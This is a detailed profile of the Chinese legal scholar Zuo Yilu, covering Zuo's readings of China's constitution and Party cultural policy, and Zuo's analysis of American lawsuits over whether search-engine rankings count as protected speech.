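# Zuo Yilu: career and work on free speech, algorithms and AI

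## Education, posts and main publications

Zuo Yilu (左亦鲁) is a scholar of constitutional law at Peking University Law School in Beijing who writes about freedom of speech in China and the United States. Much of Zuo's work on the United States is about how well free speech law, which developed around individuals speaking in public, handles mass media, search engines and, possibly, intelligent machines. In work on China, Zuo examines what the constitution guarantees ordinary people, and whether that guarantee covers culture as well as politics.

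Most of what is firmly known about Zuo's career comes from author notes in journals. Zuo was a postdoctoral fellow at Peking University when the *Pacific Basin Law Journal*, an American journal, published Zuo's *People Should Be Masters in Both Political and Cultural Areas* (2016). When the Chinese journal *Global Law Review* published Zuo's *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and Speech", 2018), its note listed Zuo as an assistant professor at the university's law school. Zuo therefore moved from fellow to faculty member between the two publications. The note for Zuo's *Ideological and Cultural Policy as Speech Policy* (2024) lists the same law school but no rank. None of the three notes lists a degree, a date of appointment or a course.

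In the 2016 note, Zuo thanks seven people for their suggestions. The first four listed, Paul Gewirtz, Owen Fiss, Jack Balkin and Robert Post, are professors at Yale Law School. Another, Taisu Zhang, holds a chair at Yale and a position on the global faculty of Peking University's law school, according to ChinaFile. The acknowledgement shows that Zuo had contact with these scholars, but not that Zuo studied in the United States, since scholars often comment on drafts by people who never studied with them.

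The influence of Fiss, Post and Balkin on Zuo's work is much easier to document. Zuo took the figure of the "street-corner speaker" from Fiss and translated a book by Post. The first footnote of Zuo's 2018 article cites Balkin for the idea that people now live in an "algorithmic society". In 2024 Zuo cited Balkin again to support the complaint that legal scholars think of free speech too narrowly, as a political right that exists to serve political values.

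There is less evidence about Zuo's teaching. In September 2018 Peking University Law School opened the first class of six compulsory courses to the public, and Wang Lei taught the one on constitutional law. That December the school followed with ten lectures by teachers of large courses, none of them on constitutional law. Zuo is not among the lecturers in either series. Little can be concluded from this, because a course on comparative free speech would most likely be a small elective, which would not have fit either series.

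### The First Amendment and the street-corner speaker

Two ideas run through nearly everything Zuo writes about the United States, and a reader without legal training needs both.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press. Its text names only Congress, but American courts now apply it to every level of government, including town councils and public schools. It does not bind private parties, so a newspaper can refuse to print a pamphlet even though a city would probably violate the amendment by jailing someone for handing it out. Anyone who believes a statute violates the amendment can ask a court to set the statute aside. The courts' power to do so gives the amendment its force and explains why so much American free speech scholarship consists of arguments about court judgments.

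*Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, summarizes what the courts protect in practice. The core of the doctrine is the right of speakers to convey the message they choose without government repression or retaliation. A smaller body of law protects listeners when the state tries to cut them off from information, and a rule against compelled speech lets people refuse when the government orders them to say something. Most of the time these protections serve both speakers and listeners, because silencing a speaker also deprives an audience. But their interests can conflict. If a law forces a broadcaster to give time to its critics, the audience may hear more while the broadcaster loses some control over what it transmits, and a judge then has to decide whose interest the First Amendment mainly serves.

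The other idea is Fiss's street-corner speaker. Someone on a soapbox addresses passers-by, the speech annoys the authorities, and the law protects the speaker when a police officer moves in. Fiss used this scene to sum up how American lawyers, often without noticing it, pictured free speech. The speaker is an individual with nothing but a voice, and the state is the only threat. The law need only keep the officer away, and a healthy public debate should follow.

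Fiss doubted that last step. In the essay *Free Speech and Social Structure*, which Zuo cites from Fiss's 1996 collection *Liberalism Divided*, Fiss argued that modern citizens learn about public affairs from newspapers and broadcasters, not on street corners. These outlets are expensive to run and few in number, and their owners decide who gets heard. A rule designed to protect street-corner speakers also protects those owners, even when they leave out whole points of view. Public debate can therefore be poor even when the law protects every speaker from the state. Fiss concluded that government regulation may sometimes serve free speech by widening the range of voices that reach the public.

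This argument is serious, but it has an equally serious drawback, because somebody has to judge when a debate has become too narrow. On Fiss's account, that will often be an official, whom lawyers who held the older picture learned to distrust. How much this danger matters depends largely on whether one fears governments or media owners more. Zuo has applied the figure to search engines and machines, well beyond the broadcasters that worried Fiss, and has written a book about it.

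### Publications from 2012 to 2024

Zuo's published work begins on Fiss's ground, with a 2012 article on American free speech in the age of mass media.

In 2014 the China University of Political Science and Law Press published Zuo's Chinese translation of Post's *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom*, a theory of the First Amendment for the modern state. In public debate, the law treats all opinions as equal, and the government may not punish citizens for being wrong. But a democracy also needs reliable knowledge, such as whether a drug works, and the disciplines that produce it treat opinions as unequal when they fail students, reject papers and discard bad results. Post argues that free speech therefore serves two separate ends. Open debate lets citizens see the government as answerable to them, while expert knowledge lets them govern themselves competently. Academic freedom serves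 the second end, so Post would let scholars judge scholarship.

Zuo later drew on the translation, citing the Chinese edition in four footnotes of the 2018 article. Three of them concern the difficulty of defining "speech". The US Supreme Court had tried to do so in *Spence v. Washington* (1974) by asking whether a person intended to convey a particular message and whether those who received it were likely to understand it. A suicide bombing can pass both parts of that test, since the bomber means to send a message and the public understands it, but no court would extend the First Amendment to the attack. Post argues that a judge cannot settle what the Constitution protects just by labelling an act an "idea" or "speech itself". Much of Zuo's later impatience with definitions comes from this argument.

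In the 2016 article, Zuo turned to China, arguing that its constitution protects free speech through three articles, where most readers see only one, and that the protection covers culture as well as politics. Zuo later summarised a 2017 work on the same theme as dealing with how the internet had empowered ordinary Chinese citizens to make and spread culture.

In a 2018 article on algorithms, Zuo returned to American law and examined whether a search engine's results count as the company's own speech. By 2024 Zuo was writing about China again, tracing the Communist Party's cultural policy from the 1940s to the 2000s in search of a tradition that might support speech rights.

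Zuo has moved back and forth between American and Chinese law, and between constitutional theory and technology. The translation of Post and the article on algorithms present American law in Chinese, while the 2016 and 2024 articles present China in English, so Zuo is writing largely for readers who know the other system better. The 2016 article opens by observing that Americans asked about free speech would name the First Amendment, whereas a Chinese citizen would probably name Article 35. Zuo then has to persuade sceptics that a constitution the government has long treated as "window-dressing" deserves close reading. The 2018 article illustrates American doctrine with Beijing roast duck and Beijing air pollution, and in it Zuo has to explain why American cases should matter in China. Part of the answer is that the big technology companies operate across borders and use the same legal arguments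 wherever they go. The timing also helped, because the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had run a series of commentaries in 2017 attacking the algorithms that recommend news.

When writing about the United States, Zuo works mostly from court judgments. That method is of little use for China, where, as Zuo wrote in 2016, courts cannot cite the constitution when they decide cases. In that year's article, Zuo relies instead on the constitution's wording, comparing it with the three earlier constitutions of 1954, 1975 and 1978 and a newly discovered draft from 1953. In the 2024 article, Zuo moves further from ordinary legal sources and uses Mao Zedong's essays and Party policy. Zuo defends this choice on the ground that until very recently policy in China served the same function as law does elsewhere, but concedes that this policy may have restricted more speech than it protected.

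## Free speech in China's constitution and cultural policy

In the 2016 paper, Zuo reads three articles of China's current constitution, adopted in 1982, together as the country's free speech clause. Article 35, the familiar one, protects the freedom to speak, publish, assemble, form associations, march and demonstrate. Article 41 lets citizens criticise any state organ or official and file complaints against those who break the law or neglect their duties. Officials must look into these complaints and may not retaliate, and citizens can claim compensation for losses the state causes by infringing their rights. Article 47 gives citizens the freedom to do research, create literature and art, and engage in "other cultural pursuits". It also commits the state to encouraging and assisting creative work that serves the people's interests.

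Article 41 is the easier addition because criticism of officials is plainly political speech. Article 47 is a bolder choice, as scholars had mostly ignored it and those who noticed it tended to call it an academic freedom clause. Zuo reads it as a "right to cultural construction", the right of ordinary people to take part in making their culture. Zuo uses the British critic Raymond Williams's broad definition of culture as "a whole way of life". The right therefore covers having a say in a society's morals and in how its people define themselves, as well as writing songs and novels. Zuo criticizes even sympathetic writers on China, including Fiss, for taking a narrowly political view of free speech.

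### From the preamble to Article 47

Zuo begins with the preamble, whose legal force Chinese scholars dispute. Zhang Qianfan, also of Peking University, regards it as a political statement with no legal effect. Han Dayuan of Renmin University argues that the constitution is one document and that nobody has authority to discard parts of it. Zuo sides with Han but does not claim full legal force for the preamble. In Zuo's view, it creates no rights but should guide how people read the articles that do.

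Zuo condenses that guidance into one sentence, "the people are masters of the country". The preamble is largely a history of how the Chinese people lost control of their country after the First Opium War of 1840 and regained it in 1949, but it opens by crediting them with having "jointly created a culture of grandeur". Zuo infers that the drafters saw China as a cultural community before a political one, and therefore that the people should be masters in culture too. Article 2 supports this, because under it the people manage "economic and cultural undertakings" as well as affairs of state.

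The whole argument depends on this step, which is open to challenge. Another scholar, Chen Duanhong, finds five fundamental laws in the same preamble, and the first is that the Communist Party leads the people. Zuo reports Chen's list but prefers a single principle, citing Mao's 1949 speech "The Chinese People Have Stood Up!" and the national anthem. Neither citation justifies leaving out the Party's leadership, which the preamble mentions several times, when interpreting the articles on speech.

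The order of the constitution's chapters gives firmer support. The constitutions of 1954, 1975 and 1978 all put the structure of the state before the rights of citizens, and the 1982 drafters reversed the two. Their report from February 1982 said they did this to show that state institutions exist "for the interests of the people". On Zuo's reading, citizens have rights so that they can run their country, and any speech that helps them do so, in politics or in culture, deserves protection.

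The difference matters for work with no political message. Suppose a factory worker posts a love song online and a local official orders the website to remove it. Article 35's wording does not exclude songs, but if only that article counts, the songwriter has a weak case. A lawyer who values free speech for its service to politics has little reason to defend a love song, and might rank it below political speech, as some American theorists would. Under Zuo's reading, the song needs no political value, because Article 47 explicitly protects artistic creation by citizens in general, including amateurs.

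The songwriter could still lose, because Article 51 forbids citizens to use any of their rights against the interests of the state or society. Article 47 also limits state help to work "conducive to the interests of the people", though that condition does not apply to the freedom itself. Fiss drew attention to Article 51 in 1986. Zuo cites the point but does not say how far Article 51 limits Article 47.

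Treating three articles as one clause may also weaken the protection it gives. Du Qiangqiang (2011), comparing Articles 35 and 41, argued that the wider a right's scope, the weaker its protection. On that view, the state needs a stronger reason to restrict a complaint against an official than to restrict speech in general. Zuo widens the clause without ranking the kinds of speech it covers, so it is unclear whether the love song would get as much protection as the complaint.

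### Four constitutions and a draft

Zuo argues that the three parts of the clause appear in all of China's constitutions since 1954, including the two that most scholars prefer to ignore.

| Constitution | Political expression | Supervising officials | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Article 87: the same six freedoms as today, with material support from the state | Article 97: complaints and compensation | Article 95: citizens' freedom to research and create |
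| 1975 | Article 28 adds the right to strike; Article 13 adds the "big four freedoms" | Article 27: complaints, but no compensation | No citizens' right; Article 12 imposes proletarian dictatorship over culture |
| 1978 | Article 45 keeps the right to strike and the big four | Article 55: complaints and appeals | Article 52 restores the citizens' freedom |
| 1982 | Article 35: the six freedoms, without the promise of material support | Article 41 adds criticism and a duty to respond | Article 47: citizens' freedom, with state encouragement |

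The 1975 constitution came out of the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed class enemies that Mao began in 1966. Its "big four freedoms" were speaking out freely, airing views fully, holding great debates and writing big-character posters, which were large handwritten notices denouncing people or policies. Mao had written one himself in 1966 as his first move against Liu Shaoqi, the head of state. On paper, no Chinese constitution has been more generous to political speech. But the article granting these freedoms said they were meant to strengthen the Party's leadership and the dictatorship of the proletariat. A dictatorship of one class needs an enemy, and the authorities could strip anyone of their rights by labelling them one.

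The 1978 constitution moved the big four from its general principles to its chapter on rights, which Zuo takes as a demotion. In February 1980 the Party recommended deleting them, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, did so on 10 September, although an entirely new constitution followed only two years later. The NPC gave democracy, the rule of law, stability and modernisation as its reasons. Zuo finds the appeal to democracy odd, since Mao had meant the big four to create a "Great Democracy", and sees the deletion as a move back towards balance between popular power and law. In the late 1970s people across China were using posters to air grievances, most famously at Democracy Wall in Beijing. After the deletion they could no longer cite the constitution as grounds for doing so, a loss that Zuo mentions but does not assess.

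Zuo's claim of continuity is weakest for the cultural right in the 1975 constitution. Article 12 required all cultural work to "serve proletarian politics", but Zuo calls it an "upgraded" form of the right because it stood among the general principles. Zuo also notes that the only theatre allowed during the Cultural Revolution was eight "model operas". The article replaced a freedom that citizens held with a demand that the state made of them. If both count as versions of one right, almost any constitution that mentions culture would show continuity.

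The 1953 draft, which Han Dayuan discovered in 2008, is better evidence. It promised state support for the creative work of "scientists and artists". The final text of 1954 made this a freedom of "citizens", and Zuo concludes that the drafters turned a privilege for a few people into a general right. Zuo admits that no surviving document explains the change. The drafters gave most other rights in the 1954 text to "citizens" as well, so they may only have been making the wording consistent. Still, the final text does not limit the right to scholars, which is reason enough to doubt the academic freedom label.

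### Whether anyone can enforce it

None of this would help the songwriter in court. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court issued a reply in the case of Qi Yuling, concerning a violation of the constitutional right to education, and many lawyers hoped it would lead to American-style judicial review. The court withdrew the reply in 2008 without explanation. In 2016 China also had no special body, such as France's Constitutional Council, to apply the constitution instead. A sceptic can fairly question whether the constitution is worth interpreting carefully.

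Zuo gave three replies. The first was that enforcement might soon improve, so scholars should have a theory ready. Xi Jinping had complained in 2012 that mechanisms to implement the constitution were lacking, and in 2014 the Party promised the NPC and its Standing Committee a stronger supervisory role. The second was that lawyers, activists and ordinary citizens already appeal to the constitution and would do so more convincingly with a worked-out reading of it, which might in time "influence and tame the government". The third was that the constitution already contains China's history and traditions, and therefore offers a more concrete basis for a theory than Confucian values or collectivism.

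The last reply gives a reason to prefer the constitution to other sources, but it doesn't address enforcement. The appeal to citizens does, because an argument can have an effect outside court, though Zuo offers little evidence that this one has. Ten years later, the hope for better enforcement has partly come true.

The improvement came through the legislature, whose Standing Committee examines regulations and judicial interpretations under a system called "recording and review". The committee can annul regulations that conflict with the constitution. According to China Daily's *On China's system of recording and review* (2026), it now checks rules against the constitution as well as ordinary law. The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Work Report* (2026) describes constitutional review throughout the legislative process. China Daily's *China to intensify legal review* (2025) lists regulating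 public power and protecting people's rights among the aims for 2026.

These are official accounts, but there is independent evidence that the system sometimes works. In *2025 Recording & Review Report*, a newsletter on the NPC, Changhao counts a record 6,705 requests for review from citizens and organisations in 2025. The Standing Committee's legal staff disclosed 11 cases in which rules had failed review. Shanghai, for instance, had refused permanent household registration to applicants with a criminal record. The reviewers found this inconsistent with the spirit of the constitution's guarantee of equality, as well as with national law and Party policy. The city dropped the rule in November 2025.

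None of the cases Changhao highlights concerns speech. The system also reviews only general rules, so the songwriter could challenge a regulation the official relied on, but not the order to remove the song. Zuo was right that the constitution would come to matter more, but this has so far produced few results for free speech.

Zuo has since adapted the 2016 argument to the new system. In another 2024 article, *合宪性审查中的宪法精神* ("The Constitutional Ethos in Constitutionality Review"), Zuo observes that the constitution's "ethos" or "spirit" has become a formal standard of review, and distinguishes three meanings of the term: a general respect for the constitution, the constitution's purpose, and a standard alongside its provisions and principles. Zuo argues that only the third is specific enough for reviewers to apply. The Shanghai decision invoked only the spirit of a particular provision. A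 reviewer who accepted Zuo's version could test a censorship rule against the ideal that the people are masters of the country.

### Party policy as speech policy

In the 2024 English-language article, Zuo looks for the origins of the cultural ideal in Party policy, which for decades functioned as law in determining what people could write, stage and publish. The article covers 1940 to 2011, with a short epilogue on Xi, and relies mainly on leaders' speeches and Party resolutions.

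Zuo starts with Mao's essay *On New Democracy* (1940), written while China was at war with Japan. Mao wanted a culture that would serve workers and peasants and "gradually become their very own". Zuo sees two stages in this phrase, in which others first make culture for the people and then the people make it themselves. The Party never got far beyond the first. In 1942, Mao spoke to artists at Yan'an about how they could serve the masses. This focus was understandable when more than 80% of the population could not read, but Zuo thinks the Party still lacks a clear idea of how the people are to become authors.

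In 1956 Mao proposed the "Two Hundreds Policy", named after a slogan about a hundred flowers blooming and a hundred schools of thought competing. Zuo considers it probably the most speech-friendly policy in the history of the People's Republic. Mao argued that officials should not ban styles of art or schools of science, and that even Marxism should face criticism, because ideas raised in a hothouse grow weak. This resembles the American idea of a marketplace in which truth wins by competition, but Mao spoke instead of "struggle", a word Zuo calls a "time bomb". Competitors remain fellow citizens, but people who struggle against each other can become enemies, and Mao wrote of enemies that "we simply deprive them of their freedom of speech". The Anti-Rightist Campaign followed directly, and the Cultural Revolution later. Zuo sees these reversals as a result of how Mao conceived the policy,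 not as a betrayal of it.

After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping adopted a policy of "No Dispute", under which the Party would stop arguing about ideology and concentrate on growth. Deng promised writers "no arbitrary meddling", and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao largely kept his approach. Zuo credits the policy with a cultural thaw but blames it for a "vacuum" of values that money filled. In a 2013 Ipsos survey that Zuo cites, 71% of Chinese respondents measured their success by what they owned, compared with 21% of Americans. Zuo's account ends in 2011, when the Party's Central Committee made culture the topic of a full meeting for the first time.

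Zuo believes this record could help speech because the state has a duty to support speakers as well as to leave them alone. Zuo concedes that the Party has done poorly at leaving speakers alone but sees a strong tradition behind the duty to support them, and wants citizens to hold the Party to its promises.

Zuo's own account of the 1980s fits this conclusion badly. Zuo says many Chinese intellectuals remember the decade as the freest time since 1949, and that the Party stepped back from culture in those years. The vacuum that followed was a shortage of shared values, and a survey about possessions does not measure whether people could speak freely. Appealing to the Party's promises is also risky. Ge Chen, writing in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, describes a new constitutional doctrine of "party supremacy" that the Party uses to legitimise comprehensive control of speech. If Chen is right,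 citizens who invoke the Party's cultural mission may strengthen the authority that censors them.

### Tu Kai's case for separation

Like Zuo, Tu Kai, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's law school, objects to treating culture as an appendage of political speech, but Tu draws the opposite conclusion. In *论文化权利与表达自由的界分* ("On Separating Cultural Rights from Freedom of Expression", 2020), Tu argues that when the two are treated together, any tightening of limits on political speech also hurts culture. Tu would therefore leave expression to the political system, meaning the Party and its internal rules, and cultural rights to the legal system.

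Tu claims that China already works roughly this way. Chinese Marxists have long distinguished artistic from political questions, and since the 1990s the Party has accepted that cultural works are commodities, but not that news is. Article 47 of the constitution is separate from Articles 35 and 41, and statutes on copyright, film and public cultural services protect cultural interests, while Party rules govern most political journalism. Government ministries handle much of culture, while the Party's propaganda department oversees the news. Tu concludes that the state does not need to punish commercial "subculture" work through administrative or criminal law, and that critics and the market can judge it.

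The love song would do well under Tu's scheme, perhaps better than under Zuo's, because ordinary statutes already protect its author's economic interests. A song mocking a corrupt mayor would not do well, because Tu would first have to decide whether it was culture or politics, and the Party would control it if it was politics. Zuo could defend it under all three articles. The two also disagree about whom the cultural right is for. Tu wants to free the "cultural elite", arguing that the workers and peasants who made the revolution were relatively backward in science and culture. Zuo reads Article 47 as a challenge to that elite's monopoly.

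Neither Tu nor Zuo has answered the other. Tu does not cite Zuo's 2016 article on the constitution. To support the separation, Tu cites another of Zuo's articles from that year, on advertising law, in which Zuo argued that advertising, academic speech and professional speech follow a different logic from public debate. Zuo's 2024 article does not list Tu in its references.

Tu's proposal would require less of the Party, so it is easier to imagine in practice, and Deng's thaw suggests that art can gain when leaders stop treating it as politics. But the Party can also reclaim what it has left to the law. Film has had its own statute since 2016 and earns a lot of money, so on Tu's theory it should belong to the legal system, but the government reorganisation of 2018 returned it to the political side. Tu admits that this does not appear to fit the theory, and expects some division between film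 production and distribution to emerge in time.

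## Whether an algorithm's results are speech

In the 2018 article, Zuo describes an objection that American technology companies raise before the details of a regulation are even considered. They argue that an algorithm's results are the company's own speech, so an order to change a search ranking is an order to change what the company says. Borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, Zuo calls free speech a "wild card" against regulation. By 2018 the companies had won every court case in which they made this argument. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expected them to keep making it, even against rules meant to protect their own users' free speech.

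### Three lawsuits over search results

Search King, an Oklahoma web-hosting company, started a business called PRAN in 2002. PRAN placed clients' advertisements and links on websites that scored well in PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, which ran from 1 to 10. Since a link from a high-scoring site also raised the score of the page it pointed to, PRAN was in effect selling higher placement in Google's results. In August 2002, Search King's own score fell to 4 after about a year and a half at 7, and PRAN's score of 2 disappeared. Search King sued. Google admitted changing the scores on purpose, saying that PRAN damaged the integrity of its rankings.

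The score returned to its old level that November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*, but Search King continued the suit "as a matter of principle". In January 2003, a federal trial court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the rankings, and in May it dismissed the case. It reasoned that a PageRank is an opinion about a website's significance to a query, and that other search engines rate that significance differently.

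Zuo thinks the decisive step was an unstated comparison of searching to asking a question. If someone asks where to find good roast duck in Beijing, the answer is the speaker's opinion and the law protects it. Once a query counts as a question, the ranking counts as an answer, and calculating it counts as speaking. Treating the score as an opinion also defeated Search King's fallback argument that the lowered score was false speech. American law does not recognise false opinions, and an opinion on a matter of public concern keeps its full protection unless the other side proves that it contains a factual error. The court saw "no conceivable way" to prove a site's relative significance false, a line Reason quoted in *Google News* (2003).

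Zuo thinks the ruling asserts more than it argues. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a blog post about the January order, objected that a program generates the rankings automatically, so they need not reflect any person's judgment. That is a fair point about PageRank in general, but this founding case on algorithms as speech concerned a human decision to override the algorithm and downgrade Search King. The lawyer Martin Samson points out in *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* that Google conceded its normal algorithm would have ranked Search King higher.

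The next plaintiff, Christopher Langdon, wanted Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to advertise his two websites. According to Samson's *Christopher Langdon v. Google Inc., et al*, one was about official corruption in North Carolina and the other listed atrocities by the Chinese government, though Zuo describes both as mainly about the corruption. Google refused the advertisements under a policy against text that attacks a person or group. Langdon also accused Google of removing a site from the results for "Roy Cooper", North Carolina's attorney general, and asked a federal court in Delaware to order prominent advertisements and honest rankings.

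In February 2007 the court refused, because such an order would force the companies to speak. In terms of Zuo's example, Langdon was asking the court to make someone recommend a particular duck restaurant. This reasoning works only if a ranking is already speech. Zuo notes that the court assumed this, perhaps under the influence of *Search King*. That influence is doubtful, because the opinion did not cite the earlier case and relied on newspaper law instead, as the legal scholar Eric Goldman (2007) observed.

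Zuo is more troubled by another defence the court gave the companies, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under older media law, a newspaper's selection of material counted as its speech, and the newspaper was liable for what it printed. Section 230 separated those rights and duties for websites. Clause (c)(1) protects them from liability for material that other people provide, and clause (c)(2) protects them when they restrict material they consider objectionable. The Delaware court applied (c)(2) to Google's refusal. Zuo concludes that search engines had gained the unprecedented privilege of a speaker's rights without a speaker's duties.

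That is a reasonable complaint about Section 230, but *Langdon* is a poor illustration of it. Newspapers may also refuse advertisements, and the Delaware court relied on rulings that let them do so. Section 230 gives a search engine an advantage over a newspaper when it displays something harmful, whereas Langdon was complaining about what Google left out. Google's victory was also incomplete, because a claim against it for breach of contract survived.

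The fullest reasoning came from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Zhang v. Baidu.com Inc* (2014). Zuo says only that several New York residents sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for blocking "certain content". The plaintiffs, who promoted democracy in China, sought $16 million. They alleged that Baidu, acting for the Chinese government, kept material about the democracy movement and the Tiananmen Square protests out of its search results in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, writing that Baidu had as much right to advocate other systems of government as the plaintiffs had to advocate democracy, according to the Lincoln Daily News.

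Zuo considers the case important because Furman openly compared search engines with newspapers. Both exercise editorial judgment by selecting and arranging other people's material, and American courts treat an editor's selection as the editor's own speech. But the passage Zuo quotes as the core of the ruling comes from an argument that Furman called "strong" and then declined to adopt. Furman wrote that the court "need not resolve the scholarly debate" about search engines in general, because these plaintiffs had themselves accused Baidu of favouring some political views over others. A routine ranking of local plumbers would be a harder case. Zuo's readers could easily miss this limit because Zuo does not say what Baidu had blocked.

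Zuo overstates the case in taking the agreement among the three courts as a sign that regulators faced an almost impassable barrier. All three were trial courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and Furman described the reasoning in the two earlier cases as "somewhat sparse".

### Who can claim free speech

Zuo then considers whether the companies deserved to win, using two requirements. The subject requirement is that whoever claims free speech must be a speaker the law recognises, usually a person. The object requirement is that what they want protected must count as speech. On Fiss's street corner, the speaker on the soapbox must be a person, not a parrot or a tape recorder, and must be saying something, not just making noise.

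Most people's first objection is that a program is not a person. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, compared programs to the monster in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which learns to speak and reads Milton and Goethe. Wu wrote that being able to walk and talk does not entitle the monster to vote, and argued that programs likewise do not inherit their programmers' First Amendment rights. Pasquale's *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression* (2018) takes the same side, calling for strict limits on technological substitutes for "real thinkers and real thoughts".

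Zuo checks this intuition against the three main theories of why speech deserves protection:

- **Autonomy.** People fulfil themselves by speaking. Edwin Baker, a leading defender of this theory, limited free speech to people of flesh and blood, whom Kant said we must treat as ends. An algorithm has no self to fulfil. Zuo notes that a corporation has none either, so a strict version of the theory would also remove protection from corporate political donations.
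- **Self-government.** Citizens need open debate in order to vote wisely. Wu's remark about voting draws on this theory, since a machine is not a citizen.
- **The marketplace of ideas.** Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1919 that truth emerges from competition between ideas. Here it is the idea that matters, so in principle a company or a machine may supply it.

Zuo argues that autonomy and self-government both support Wu's side. Autonomy clearly does, though it fits American law badly because the courts protect corporations' speech. Self-government supports it less than Zuo suggests, because voters can learn a great deal from a source that has no vote, such as a foreign newspaper, and it is not obvious why a search engine should be different.

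Supporters of the companies say, as the law professor Eugene Volokh does, that an algorithm is a tool, like a pen, through which a person speaks. They mostly avoid arguing that algorithms are people. Much then depends on how one describes the person's role in producing the results. Opponents say that people create the program, which then acts without them, while supporters say that people are still expressing themselves through it.

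Zuo explains the supporters' argument with a story about Zhang San, a stock name in Chinese, like John Smith:

1. Zhang San worries about Beijing's air and starts a fortnightly printed journal. Each issue reprints the ten best articles on the subject.
2. As print declines, Zhang San moves the journal to a website, still choosing every article by hand.
3. To save work, Zhang San writes a program that finds, collects and displays the best and most popular articles on Beijing's air.
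4. The program works so well that Zhang San extends it to every subject, from local food to house prices. The website is now a search engine.

The printed journal is plainly speech, because Zhang San exercises editorial judgment in choosing the articles. Most people would accept the handmade website as speech too. Intuition changes when the website is automated, because an algorithm, unlike a pen or a word processor, seems to act by itself. Zuo regards this step as the turning point. He argues that anyone who accepts the automated website as speech will struggle to find a strong logical reason to reject the search engine, which does the same thing for more subjects.

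Zuo also gives the supporters' answer to the intuition. The program selects articles by standards that Zhang San chose, not at random, much as an assistant would after getting instructions. Another programmer's standards would produce different results. If choosing articles by Zhang San's standards is speech, writing those standards into a program should not change that.

The comparison with an assistant is persuasive for the air-quality site, where Zhang San decides the subject and what counts as good. It is less persuasive for the search engine, where the user chooses the subject and the program has to predict what that user wants. Expanding to every subject may therefore change more than the scale, because the results then depend on the user's purposes as well as Zhang San's.

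Zuo thinks the opponents have the stronger argument overall on the subject requirement, because when supporters call the algorithm a tool, they tacitly concede that it has no free speech of its own.

### What counts as speech

If a claim had to meet both requirements, the opponents' stronger argument on one of them should have been enough to win. Zuo explains their defeats by arguing that American courts have gradually let the object requirement replace the subject requirement. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court said that speech informs the public equally well whether it comes from a corporation or an individual. In *Citizens United* (2010), Justice Antonin Scalia added that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers.

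That makes it important to know what speech is, but definitions have not helped much. The *Spence* test covers too much, and it may also wrongly exclude a Jackson Pollock painting or Arnold Schoenberg's music, because much of the audience may find no particular message in them. Lawyers therefore tend to argue by comparison with things the courts already protect.

The most useful comparison for search engines is with newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates the right to a free, similarly prominent reply in any newspaper that had attacked them. The Court held that a newspaper is more than a passive container for other people's words and that the choice of what to print is protected. In 1995 it added that speakers need not create every item they present. Supporters of treating search results as speech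 argue that a search engine's selection resembles a newspaper's editing and, since editing is speech, the selection must be too. Stuart Minor Benjamin's *Algorithms and Speech* (2013), an American article with the same title as Zuo's, similarly concludes that existing doctrine would cover many algorithmic decisions that communicate something substantive.

Wu replied that people ask each other whether they saw the article in today's *New York Times*, even if an outsider wrote it, but nobody asks whether you saw Google's article. Readers do not seem to regard search results as Google speaking. Zuo has some sympathy for this view but thinks precedent is against it. Whitney (2018), in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, went further and questioned both the editorial analogy and lawyers' reliance on analogies in general. One reason to doubt the analogy is that a newspaper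 editor can read an article before printing it, whereas no engineer has read most of the pages that a search engine ranks. Furman's answer in the Baidu case was that engineers build their judgments about what users will find useful into the algorithm. This makes the engineers responsible for a general standard, which is a more limited kind of editing than choosing a front page.

Opponents also argue that an algorithm's results are not speech because a machine does part of the work. Supporters cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected video games as speech. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and that interaction with the player does not change that. It noted that children's books had let readers choose the plot since at least 1969. It also quoted Judge Richard Posner's view that all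 literature is interactive, and that the best literature is the most interactive.

Supporters conclude from this that automation cannot be disqualifying, since games are more automatic than search engines, and that search engines have at least as good a claim to protection, since they spread ideas more obviously than games do. Zuo rightly considers *Brown* much weaker support than *Tornillo*. People write a game's story and dialogue, however much the software does afterwards, and the Court protected games for those familiar elements. A search engine's owner, by contrast, usually writes none of the pages in the results.

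Still, Zuo judges the supporters to be ahead on the object requirement, less because of theory than because courts have protected so many unusual forms of expression that they find it hard to exclude algorithms.

### The Supreme Court and TikTok in 2024

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) supported Zuo's judgment on the object requirement. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It reasoned that the platforms write content standards and use algorithms to enforce them, so the resulting feed is their own expression, like a newspaper's opinion page. The majority relied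 heavily on *Tornillo* and cited *Brown* for the principle that new technology does not change the basic rules.

The majority also rejected an argument much like Wu's. Texas's defenders had said that nobody would mistake a user's post for Facebook's opinion, and the Court replied that protection had never depended on the risk of such a mistake. The majority rejected Fiss's view as well, writing that a state may use competition law to widen the public's access to information but may not override private editors to create a better balance of views.

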